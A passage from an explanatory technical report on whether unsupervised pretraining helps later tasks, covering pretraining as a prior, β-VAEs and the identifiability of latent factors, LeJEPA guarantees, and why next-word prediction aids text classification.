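This contradicted a 2007 paper by Bengio and colleagues, who had cut the top layer to 20 units so that it could no longer memorise the training set on its own. Only their networks without pretraining made training errors (0.59%), which they took as evidence that pretraining makes optimisation easier. But they had stopped training early, which is itself a form of regularisation. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment without stopping early, the pretrained networks had higher training error than the networks without pretraining, but still had lower test error.

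If pretraining acts as a regulariser, it should help large networks and may harm small ones that are already short of capacity. Erhan and colleagues also tested this by varying the layer size from 25 to 800 units. Pretraining helped the large networks at every depth and hurt the small ones. They suggested that a small layer has room only for the main variations in the images, few of which may matter for telling digits apart.

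However, the common penalties on large weights improved results on MNIST far less than pretraining did, so pretraining must have been contributing something more specific than regularisation alone.

### Where training starts as a prior

It may seem odd that a starting point can regularise a network that is then free to change all its weights. Erhan and colleagues answered that the network is much less free than it looks. Let θ stand for all the weights together, and think of the training error as a landscape over the possible values of θ. Backpropagation moves downhill and normally ends in the valley where it began. Let valley k have volume vₖ, and suppose that a random start lands in it with probability rₖ and pretraining with probability πₖ. Then, for any θ in valley k,

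P(θ) = rₖ / vₖ without pretraining, and P(θ) = πₖ / vₖ with it.

Pretraining acts as a prior, a probability P(θ) assigned to each setting θ of the weights before training on the labels begins, with −log P(θ) as a penalty. Suppose the training loss has 1,000 valleys of equal volume, and random starts land in all of them equally often, while pretraining lands in only ten, also with equal frequency. In those ten, the prior is 100 times as high as it is with random starts, so the penalty is lower by ln 100 ≈ 4.6. In the other 990, the prior is zero and the penalty is infinite. This restriction helps if the ten valleys contain good classifiers, but hurts if they contain networks that model ink well and digits badly, because fine-tuning within a valley can't correct that.

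Erhan and colleagues offered the formula as an illustration, since nobody can calculate the πₖ, but they had some evidence for the idea behind it. As fine-tuning went on, they compared the outputs that 50 pretrained networks and 50 networks without pretraining gave on the test digits. The two groups' outputs started in different regions and stayed there, and the pretrained group's region was much smaller. In another experiment, they trained networks on a stream of ten million examples and replaced a different tenth of it each time. Changing the earliest examples affected the final network more than changing those in the middle, as expected if early training determines which valley the network ends up in. Pretraining made networks less sensitive to such changes. The last examples also had a large effect, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to a learning rate that never decreased.

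An ordinary prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but pretraining should keep its influence if later training never leaves the valley where pretraining put the network. To test this, Erhan and colleagues produced a practically unlimited supply of labelled digits by bending and stretching the MNIST images. The pretrained networks made 2.5 million updates without labels and 7.5 million with them, while the others made 10 million with labels. The advantage of pretraining did not fade, and networks without pretraining still did worse with three layers than with one.

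In this experiment, the pretrained network also made fewer errors on its training examples, which seems to suggest that pretraining makes optimisation easier. Erhan and colleagues saw no real conflict with their explanation, because when examples almost never repeat, training error and test error measure almost the same thing, so reaching a better valley in the error surface lowers both.

The experiment with unlimited digits is the best evidence for the transfer claim from this period, because a shortage of labels cannot explain the result. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Every digit was a distortion of an MNIST original, so the stream contained no new handwriting, and Erhan and colleagues used only one random start for each kind of network. They also warned that other data might lead to other conclusions, and their networks used a kind of unit that researchers soon abandoned.

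### Supervised training catches up

That unit was the sigmoid, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The curve's slope is at most 1/4, so, ignoring the weights, three layers of sigmoids multiply the correction signal by at most 1/64. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why random starts did so poorly. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) then tried a simpler unit, the rectifier. It outputs max(0, a), where a is its total input, and its slope is 1 whenever it is on. They compared the rectifier with the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve, on four sets of images.

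| Data set | Labelled training images | Error with S-shaped units: random start → pretrained | Error with rectifiers: random start → pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 1.57% → 1.16% | 1.43% → 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 52.62% → 50.79% | 50.86% → 49.96% |
| NORB toys | 233,000 | 19.29% → 17.66% | 16.40% → 16.46% |
| NISTP distorted characters | 82 million | 36.46% → 35.89% | 32.64% → 32.86% |

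With S-shaped units, pretraining lowered the error on every set, even the one with 82 million labels, which is consistent with what Erhan and colleagues had found. With rectifiers, it helped on the two small sets but not on the two large ones. The advantage that had persisted even with unlimited data therefore seems to have come largely from using units that were hard to train from a random start. Bengio co-wrote the paper that did most to weaken the case for pretraining, and he had also co-written the one with the strongest evidence for it.

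In 2012 Hinton's group in Toronto, which included Sutskever, trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs and won that year's ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin. The network started from random weights. It used rectifiers and was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small feature detectors at every position in the image. To limit overfitting, the group used dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, and augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, such as shifted or mirrored ones.

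Together, these methods provided the benefits that Erhan and colleagues had credited to pretraining. Rectifiers made optimisation easier, while dropout and augmentation regularised the network. Augmentation also supplies by hand what pretraining has to discover, that a shifted object is still the same object. Hinton's results on MNIST had already suggested this. Adding shifted copies of the digits reduced his pretrained network's error from 1.12% to 0.65%, but it reduced the support vector machine's error from 1.4% to 0.56%, below the network's. Hinton presumed that the copies helped his network less because pretraining had already captured some of the geometry.

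### Fifty unlabelled images for each label, or one

By 2014 the leading methods no longer used unsupervised pretraining. In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) asked whether it still helped when combined with the new methods. They built a convolutional autoencoder with rectifiers, pretrained it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs of ten kinds of object, and then fine-tuned it with varying numbers of labels.

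With 100 labels per class, or 50 unlabelled images for each labelled one, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.09 points from a baseline of 44.3%. Augmentation alone added 2.67 points and dropout alone 0.59. All three together added 15.86, more than twice the sum of their separate gains, so at this ratio the other two did not replace what pretraining contributed. The benefit of pretraining shrank quickly as labels were added. When every image had a label, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.67 points from a baseline of 80.2%.

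That loss is 67 of the 10,000 test images, so it should not carry much weight. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, with slightly shifted copies added to the training images, Paine and colleagues found a gain of 8.44 points at fifty to one and 0.91 points at one to one. When they combined full labels, augmentation and dropout, the network scored 86.44% with pretraining and 86.70% without. The effect at one to one is probably close to zero, but the large gain at fifty to one appears in both comparisons.

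Pretraining also helped on STL-10, a dataset designed for testing unsupervised learning, where Paine and colleagues used 100,000 unlabelled images and 1,000 labelled ones. It raised accuracy from 62.01% to 65.88%. Randomly changing the colours of the labelled images, which uses the human knowledge that an object's name seldom depends on its exact hue, raised accuracy more, to 68.51%, without any pretraining. Adding pretraining to the colour changes then gained only another 1.69 points.

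The ratio of unlabelled to labelled images cannot fully explain when pretraining helped, because it helped in the early MNIST experiments, which also had one unlabelled image per label. By 2014, networks had become better at learning from labels alone. For image classifiers of this period, the transfer claim therefore held where labels were scarce or supervised training was poor, and the second condition was disappearing. Pretraining later returned on a far larger scale in text.

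### Strokes, digits and a hypothetical world

These experiments tested even the transfer claim narrowly. The claim is about many tasks, but the MNIST networks were pretrained on digits and then tested only on classifying them. Nobody used the same pretrained layers to estimate the slant of a stroke or identify the writer.

In 2006, Hinton and colleagues came close to claiming that their network had learned a model of the world. They said the pictures it generated showed what it had "in mind", and that they did not mean "mind" as a metaphor. In their view, a mental state is the state of a hypothetical outside world in which the internal representation would be accurate perception. By that standard the network represented a world, but one containing only single, centred digits, with no pen or hand and nothing that changed over time or responded to an action.

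Erhan and colleagues looked for the patterns that most strongly activated each unit in their pretrained networks. They found detectors for strokes in the first layer, parts of digits in the second, and whole digits in the third. The upper layers of networks without pretraining were harder to interpret. The patterns show that the features became more complex with depth, but not that any unit tracked one latent variable, such as slant, independently of the others. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the higher layers did increasingly separate the factors behind the images, as Bengio's argument requires, but left this for others to test.

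## Recovering the hidden factors behind the data

Bengio's argument depends on the network finding the separate factors behind its data. This raises the mathematical question of whether a network that models P(x) perfectly must have the true factors as its latent variables. Statisticians call such a guarantee identifiability. It usually allows some harmless ambiguity, since no data could show which factor should come first or whether "steeper" should be positive or negative.

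A representation is *disentangled* if each of its numbers changes with one factor and stays nearly constant when the others change. Most attempts to learn such a representation without labels have started from the same model.

### The variational autoencoder and its β

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, a generative model with an explicit place for latent variables. It assumes that the world first draws the latents z from a simple distribution p(z), the prior, and then draws the data x from p(x|z). The prior is usually a set of independent Gaussians (bell curves) with mean 0 and variance 1. A network called the decoder supplies p(x|z). The probability of a video is then

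p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz,

which adds up every setting of the latents that could have produced it. For a neural decoder this integral is too hard to compute. Kingma and Welling therefore added an encoder, which estimates the settings that probably lie behind a given x. Its estimate, q(z|x), has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

L = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

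To compute the reconstruction term, E_q[log p(x|z)], the computer draws z from the encoder's estimate and checks how probable the decoder then makes the original video. The KL term penalizes information in the estimate by measuring how far the estimate departs from the prior. For a single latent, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every video, the penalty is zero, but the output contains no information about the video. If it gives μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is worthwhile only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that.

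L never exceeds log p(x), and the difference between them equals the divergence between the encoder's estimate and the correct distribution p(z|x). To train the encoder by backpropagation, Kingma and Welling wrote each sample as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise that does not depend on the weights.

A team at Google DeepMind then changed one number. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a constant β:

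L = E_q[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Setting β above 1 increases the penalty on information in the latent code, so the network has to describe each image more economically. The prior also favours codes whose parts are independent. Higgins and colleagues reasoned that if independent factors produced the images, the code with the lowest penalty should give each factor its own latent. On photographs of celebrities, with β = 250, separate latents came to control head direction, emotion and hairstyle. In an ordinary VAE, changing the head direction also changed the emotion, glasses and apparent gender. On pictures of chairs, the β-VAE learned separate latents for chair width and leg style without labels for either.

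The higher β also made the reconstructions lose fine detail, and Higgins and colleagues warned that the likelihood of the data is a poor guide to disentanglement. They chose β either with a score that requires some known factors or by looking at the pictures the model produced. Both methods relied on human knowledge of what the factors should be, which the unlabelled images did not supply.

### Different causes, identical data

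Let z₁ be the angle of the ramp and z₂ the brightness of the lamp, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose they are independent and Gaussian, and that the camera turns them into a video x = g(z₁, z₂). Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

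Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new latents are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder can recover z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and then apply g, so it generates every video with the same probability as before. But u₁ mixes angle and brightness. A steep ramp under a bright lamp (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0), and the same ramp under a dim lamp (1, −1) becomes (0, −1.41), so both latents change even though only the lamp did. Every other rotation also gives the same P(x), so no number of videos can distinguish between these models.

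Independent component analysis, or ICA, is the problem of recovering independent factors from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that if the mixing is linear, the factors are identifiable when they are not Gaussian. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which the second coordinate must be 0 whenever the first is at its largest. The rotated variables are therefore dependent, which reveals the rotation.

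This remedy fails when the mixing is nonlinear, as it is in a camera. Aapo Hyvärinen and P. Pajunen proved in 1999 that the problem then has far too many solutions, which Hyvärinen calls "highly non-unique" in *Publications*. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the construction behind the result: for any two variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, the function can be the rank of x₂ among all images with the same x₁, meaning the share of those images in which the second pixel is darker. The rank is spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁, and x₁ and the rank together determine both pixels. A method that requires only independence would therefore have to accept a single pixel as one of the factors.

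Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the argument to disentanglement. For any two or more independent latents that have a probability density, there are infinitely many other sets of latents with the same distribution in which every new latent depends on all the old ones. This holds even for the evenly filled square. If you stretch each side so that the distribution becomes Gaussian, rotate it, and then reverse the stretching, the square looks the same, but its new coordinates are mixtures of the original ones.

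Suppose a method separates angle from brightness perfectly. Another model, whose latents mix the two, fits the same videos equally well. If that model had generated the videos, the method would have produced the same result, and it would have been wrong. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues implies that a method must rely on assumptions that suit the data. They left open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real scenes may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit.

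Some kinds of mixing weaken the transfer claim more than others. A linear probe can still recover the angle from the rotated latents, as (u₁ − u₂)/√2, but it may not be able to after a nonlinear mixing.

### A good model with an empty code

A VAE can also model the data well without using its latents at all. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, split the VAE's score into two costs. The rate R is the average KL term. The distortion D is the average of −log p(x|z), the cost of describing the data once the latents are known. Training minimises R + D. If H is the entropy of the data, the smallest average cost of describing them, then the information I that the latents contain about the data satisfies

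H − D ≤ I ≤ R.

Suppose H is 80 nats. One model might store everything in its latents, with R = 80 and D = 0. Another might store nothing in them, with R = 0 and D = 80, and use a decoder strong enough to predict each pixel from the pixels before it. Such a decoder is already a complete model of P(x) and needs no latents. R + D is 80 for both models, so both achieve the best possible likelihood.

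Alemi and colleagues produced this failure with a toy process in which a hidden switch was in one position 70% of the time and noise blurred its effect. The observations contained 0.5 nats of information about the switch. An ordinary VAE learned the distribution of the data almost exactly but stored only 0.0002 nats in its latent. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it stored 0.4999 nats and formed two clusters that closely matched the switch's two positions. They got essentially the same results from dozens of random starts. But they chose the target of 0.5 because they knew the true process, and with real data someone would have to guess it.

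They found the same pattern on MNIST digits with a powerful decoder.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Total cost (nats) | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Good new digits, but an input 8 came back as a 3 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Kept the digit's class and stroke width |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly perfect copies, poor new digits |

The models with β = 1.10 and β = 1.00 differ by only 0.3 nats in total loss, yet one has an almost empty representation and the other a useful one. Alemi and colleagues recommended lowering β below 1 to stop strong decoders from ignoring their latents, whereas Higgins and colleagues had raised it above 1 to separate the factors. We cannot tell which value is right from the likelihood of the data.

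### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such methods work in practice. They trained 12,600 models, using six variants of the VAE and seven sets of artificial images with known factors, such as the shape, size and position of a simple figure. They trained each variant on each set with six strengths of its extra constraint and 50 random seeds, which fix the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

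They then used the way a model was trained to try to predict how disentangled it would be. The choice of variant explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Adding the strength raised this to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Models trained with a bad setting often scored higher than models trained with a good one because they had a luckier seed.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the lucky runs without labels, but Locatello and colleagues found that measures such as reconstruction error and the value of L had no consistent relation to disentanglement. They also tried carrying good settings over from one data set to another. When the score and the images stayed the same, a setting chosen this way did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance,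 when the score also changed.

If separating the factors nearly solves future tasks in advance, classifiers should need fewer labels when they use more disentangled representations. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation. They measured label efficiency by dividing the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios.

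That result is weaker than it may look. A representation that gives 40% accuracy with both few labels and many gets a perfect ratio of 1, while one that gives 90% with few and 100% with many gets only 0.9. Locatello and colleagues also pointed out that few of their models were reliably disentangled, so the experiments might have missed the benefits of real separation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that different scores for disentanglement do not always measure the same thing. The experiments therefore leave Bengio's prediction about separated factors largely untested, but they do show that these methods did not reliably separate the factors.

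### What time adds

The impossibility results apply to a learner that sees separate, unrelated examples. Locatello and colleagues suggested three ways to avoid them: let the learner interact with its environment, tell it which examples share a factor, or use the order of events in time. Hyvärinen had already used the third approach in a 2016 method, developed with H. Morioka, that relies on how the components change over time. Hyvärinen describes it as the pair's first method for identifiable nonlinear ICA. A second method, with different assumptions, followed in 2017.

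The rotated Gaussian shows why time can help. Suppose the angle has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, because someone is slowly tilting the ramp, while the flickering lamp's brightness has a correlation of only 0.1. The learner can't use the current angle to predict the next brightness. But u₁ now and u₂ in the next frame have a correlation of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, so the learner can detect that u₁ and u₂ are mixtures. If both factors had a frame-to-frame correlation of 0.8, the correlation between u₁ and the next u₂ would be zero and the rotation would stay hidden.

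### When LeJEPA recovers the latents

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for LeJEPA, a version of the JEPA design with no decoder. The paper defines a world model as a representation that recovers the latents up to a linear transformation. In this report's terms, it tracks the state of the world.

Their learner sees pairs of observations, such as two frames of a video. An unknown process g turns the latents z into the first observation and the later latents z′ into the second. Klindt and colleagues make three assumptions:

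- The latents are independent of one another and change independently.
- Their distribution is the same in both views.
- Each later latent is a function of the earlier one plus independent noise.

For the main theorem they also assume that the N latents are Gaussian and that all of them have the same correlation ρ between the two views:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. Let h(z) be the representation that the encoder gives to the observation g(z). The objective has two parts, alignment and Gaussianity:

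minimise E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) having independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1.

Alignment pulls the representations of the two views together, and the Gaussian condition prevents collapse by requiring every coordinate to vary. The condition also fixes the size of that variation, so the distance between the representations becomes 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′)hᵢ(z)]. The learner can reduce this distance only by making each coordinate more strongly correlated between the views.

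Take one latent with ρ = 0.8, so that z′ = 0.8z + 0.6η. The linear feature z has a correlation of 0.8 with its later value. For a quadratic feature, square the equation and average over the noise:

E[z′² − 1 | z] = 0.64z² + 0.36 − 1 = 0.64(z² − 1).

The feature z² − 1 therefore has a correlation of only 0.8² = 0.64. If half of a feature's variance is linear and half quadratic, its correlation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72.

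| Feature, scaled to variance 1 | Correlation between views | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: z | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Even mixture: (z + (z² − 1)/√2)/√2 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic: (z² − 1)/√2 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

In general, a component that is a Hermite polynomial of degree d, such as z (degree 1) or z² − 1 (degree 2), keeps a correlation of ρᵈ. A feature's correlation is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …, where the w's are the shares of its variance at each degree and add up to 1. This sum is at most ρ, and it reaches ρ only if the feature is entirely linear. Any nonlinearity in the representation lowers the correlation, because noise disturbs nonlinear features more than linear ones.

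At the optimum, every coordinate is a weighted sum of the true latents. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated, so they can't all copy the same latent, and the solution must be h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The encoder therefore recovers the latents from the camera's images up to Q, without reconstructing any pixels. The remaining rotation is the same ambiguity as in the two-dimensional Gaussian example.

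Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that among all worlds satisfying their three assumptions, only those with Gaussian latents carry this linear guarantee. For other distributions, the most predictable feature still rises or falls steadily with the latent, but along a curve. In ICA, by contrast, the Gaussian is the one distribution for which the method fails. The results are compatible because ICA is used to find the direction of each axis, which a Gaussian distribution alone doesn't reveal, while the guarantee only requires the representation to be linear in the latents.

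Another theorem bounds the recovery error when training is imperfect. If the alignment loss exceeds its minimum by δ, and the covariance of the representation deviates from the required one by ε, the mean squared error is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). (This D is unrelated to the distortion of Alemi and colleagues.) For ρ = 0.8, δ = 0.032 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the error is at most 0.11.

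According to the last theorem, if rotating the latent space does not change a plan's cost, the best plan in the learned representation is also the best plan in the true latents. Straight-line distance to a goal meets this condition, but a cost for moving one particular object does not, because that object no longer has its own coordinate in a rotated representation. The theorem also assumes the effects of actions are known, but a working system would still have to learn them.

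### Tests inside and outside the assumptions

On artificial data, the theory held even with thousands of latents. With 2,048 latents and a nonlinear mixing, a linear probe on the LeJEPA representation recovered more than 99.9% of the latents' variance. With 4,096 latents the figure dropped to 66%, but it returned to 99.9% when the researchers used 1,024 examples per training step instead of 256. These tests were favourable, however, because the encoder's architecture was matched to the mixing and a linear probe on the raw observations already recovered about 77% of the variance at the largest sizes.

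Klindt and colleagues ran a harder test on a simulated robot arm with two joints, where the encoder had only images. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, a linear probe recovered up to 95% of the angles' variance. When they instead took the angles from the movements of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the representation, although at the best spacing between frames a probe could still recover about 80% of the variance of each angle. In planning tests over 30 pairs of starts and goals, the encoder trained on Gaussian data did about as well as one with access to the true angles, while the encoder trained on the agent's movements produced longer paths.

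The agent's movements broke several assumptions: the angles were not Gaussian, and the joints moved at different speeds and had limits. Most recordings of purposeful behaviour will probably break them too. Klindt and colleagues advise collecting data by something close to a random walk, which is possible in a simulator but not for existing videos.

They also tested natural photographs annotated for factors such as pose and background. Linear probes on LeJEPA scored 67.7% on average, against 55.5% on raw pixels and 65.6% on DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million images. Nobody knows the true latents of a photograph, so this test shows only that the annotated factors are easier to recover with a linear probe from LeJEPA.

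Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone cannot show whether real latents are Gaussian, but they argue that quantities relevant to a task often add up many small influences, which tends to produce a Gaussian. That may be fair for the brightness of a room, but if a ramp's surface is either rough or smooth, its roughness is a latent with two values, which no rescaling can make Gaussian. Independence is also a strong assumption, since objects in a real scene push and support one another.

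### From a rotation to single factors

The remaining rotation matters to any program that acts through a few latents at a time. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left and leave a nearby knife where it is. If one learned latent mixes the positions of both, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. The paper's method removes the rotation by using the set of parts of the observation that each latent affects, called its footprint.

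Suppose an observation is four numbers. The cup affects numbers 1 and 2, and the knife affects 3 and 4, so there are four links between latents and observations. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent is a mixture of cup and knife and affects all four numbers, which makes eight links. The method therefore chooses the rotation with the fewest links. The sets of numbers that two latents affect may overlap, and one set may contain the other. A lamp that affects all four numbers and a cup that affects two have six links in total, and mixing them also gives eight.

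Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every latent, up to order and sign, if no two latents have the same footprint and the effects of different latents do not cancel out. The theorem starts from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation, so it also relies on the Gaussian assumptions. In practice, they freeze a trained encoder and use regressions on neighbouring examples to estimate how the observations change with the representation. They then search for the rotation that minimises the total absolute size of these effects, which is easier to optimise than a count of links. The method has no decoder, but it uses the raw observations for information that the representation lacks.

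In their experiments, the method separated the latents almost perfectly when their footprints differed, even if only by a single observed number. When two latents had identical footprints, it could find the pair but not tell the two apart, as the theory predicts. On image encoders trained from pixels, it did nearly as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. It also improved results on all six tests in which a program used only a few latents, including image editing and control, although for these tests the researchers started from true latents and rotated them themselves. It did not help ordinary linear probes, because a rotation neither adds nor removes information.

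Raw video can violate the condition on footprints. If two balls can each roll anywhere in the frame, both affect every pixel at some time, so their footprints are identical and the theorem does not apply. Zheng and colleagues sometimes process the observations before fitting, which could help in such cases, and they propose using temporal structure or easy interventions when footprints coincide. They have so far tested the method only on simulated and rendered data, not on a physical robot.

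## Language models: predicting text, then training for tasks

Unsupervised pretraining had almost disappeared from image recognition by 2014. It came back in text on a far larger scale, and every well-known chatbot now starts as a network trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing. Since about 2024, the companies that build these models have added more and more training by reward on problems whose answers a program can check. Language models are therefore the biggest test so far of the general-ability claim, but the result is hard to interpret because the same network goes through both kinds of training.

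### The next word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. As with the frames of the ramp video, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so a next-word predictor is a generative model of text. If s is the text so far and w is the word that really follows, the model pays

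−log₂ p(w|s)

bits for that word, as in Sutskever's compression argument. The average over all the text is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. The lowest possible loss is above zero, since nobody can predict every word, and a model reaches it only by giving each word its true probability.

Most readers would complete the sentence "She left a glass of ice cubes in the sun, and by evening it was full of ___" with "water". If "freezer" replaced "sun", they would choose "ice". The last seven words before the gap are the same in both versions, so a model that uses only those seven might give "water" and "ice" a probability of 0.4 each, for a loss of 1.32 bits either way. A model that has learned what happens to ice in the sun and in a freezer could give the right word a probability of 0.9, which would reduce the loss by about 1.2 bits, to 0.15 bits.

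Learning spelling, grammar and stock phrases also lowers the loss, and these patterns matter in almost every sentence, while melting ice rarely comes up. Like the curtain behind the ramp, the common patterns will take up a small network's capacity first. A network with capacity left over after learning them can lower its loss further only by learning what remains, some of which is knowledge about the world.

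### From fine-tuning to prompts

OpenAI trained GPT (2018) in two stages, like the pretrained image classifiers. The model, which had 117 million weights, first learned to predict the text of about 7,000 books. OpenAI then fine-tuned it on labelled examples for each task, and it beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion weights and learned from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI tested it on tasks without fine-tuning. To get a summary, for example, researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion weights, could also learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly without examples and 71.2% with them.

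The rule of Schölkopf and colleagues helps explain why prompting works. It limits what a model can learn from unlabelled data about an answer that the data leave out, but text often includes the answer. On the web, many articles are followed by summaries and many quiz questions by their solutions, so a good model of P(x) contains P(y|x) for many tasks. In a sense, GPT-3 did have labels, which people had written for other purposes, while the photographs in the earlier experiments had nothing comparable.

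### Why text came before video

In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that he had advocated self-supervised learning for many years but did not expect it to succeed mainly in language. He had worked for at least ten years on predicting video, hoping that a system trained this way would discover that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text. LeCun's 2019 slides, *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, had already rated filling in missing words as "works great!" and filling in missing parts of images as "so-so".

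LeCun's explanation is that a language model cannot predict the next word with certainty, but it can give a probability to each candidate because the number of words is limited. GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 tokens. A frame of the ramp video has 4,096 pixels with 256 possible grey values each, which allows 256⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, different frames. No network can output a probability for each one, and LeCun calls the distribution over video frames mathematically intractable.

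The finite vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. Grey values are finite too, and a network could predict a frame pixel by pixel, as it predicts a page word by word. LeCun says people have tried something similar, by cutting video into small squares and treating them like words, and that it doesn't work that well. The content of the tokens probably matters as well. Someone who writes that the ball rolled off the table has left out the curtain, the flicker of the lamp and the noise in the camera. A text predictor therefore starts from data in which people have picked out many of the factors that matter to them. If so, success with text is weak evidence that a machine can pick out such factors for itself, which is the problem LeCun now works on.

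### From a lower loss to better answers

Models that predict text better also tend to do better on tasks, but it is not obvious that they must. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves a connection for text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

A language model can classify a movie review as favourable or unfavourable by completing a sentence. We add "This movie is" to the end of the review and compare the model's probabilities for "good" and "bad" as the next word. More generally, we can give each word in the vocabulary a weight, such as a positive one for "amazing", a negative one for "boring" and zero for most others. We then multiply each word's probability by its weight and add up the results. If the sum is positive, we classify the review as favourable.

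Saunshi and colleagues call a task *natural* if a sum like this solves it well when it uses the true next-word probabilities. Let B be the largest weight the sum needs, and let τ be the loss that remains on the task. Suppose the language model's cross-entropy, measured here in nats, exceeds the lowest possible value by ε, and that texts like those in the task make up a share γ of all the text. Then a linear classifier that uses the model's own next-word probabilities has a task loss of at most

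τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to show that, on a single text, the squared difference between the model's weighted sum and the true one is at most 2B² times the model's excess loss. Next, the average excess loss on the task's texts is at most 1/γ times the average over all text, and it reaches that limit when all the excess loss is on the task's texts. Combining these bounds and taking the square root gives a bound on the task loss.

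With B = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term is 0.28, and cutting ε to a quarter would halve it. But film reviews are a small part of what people write, so γ is much smaller for them. With γ = 0.001, the term rises to 8.9. A classifier that outputs zero for every review has a loss of only 1 on one of the standard measures, so the guarantee is useless for such a task. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version that depends on how the model's errors are distributed, which is much stronger if the errors are spread evenly.

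They tested the idea on a small GPT-2 whose weights they froze.

| Task | Linear classifier on 768 internal features | Linear classifier on about 30 next-word probabilities | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 87.5% | 82.6% | 91.4% |
| The same, with an added prompt | 89.4% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| News articles, 4 classes | 90.7% | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| The same, with an added prompt | 91.1% | 86.1% | 94.4% |

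About thirty well-chosen words therefore provide most of the information needed for these tasks. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the task is natural, which is a precise form of Bengio's condition that P(x) must be structurally related to the task. The theorem also applies to any next-word predictor, including one that only counts which words follow which. It therefore supports the transfer claim but not the world-model claim, which researchers have tested separately with board games, taxi routes and orbits.

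Saunshi and colleagues could not explain why the network's internal features work better than the ones their theory covers best. Their result also covers only classification. It does not apply to mathematics problems whose solutions run to several pages, and companies turned to training with rewards for those.

### Five million verdicts

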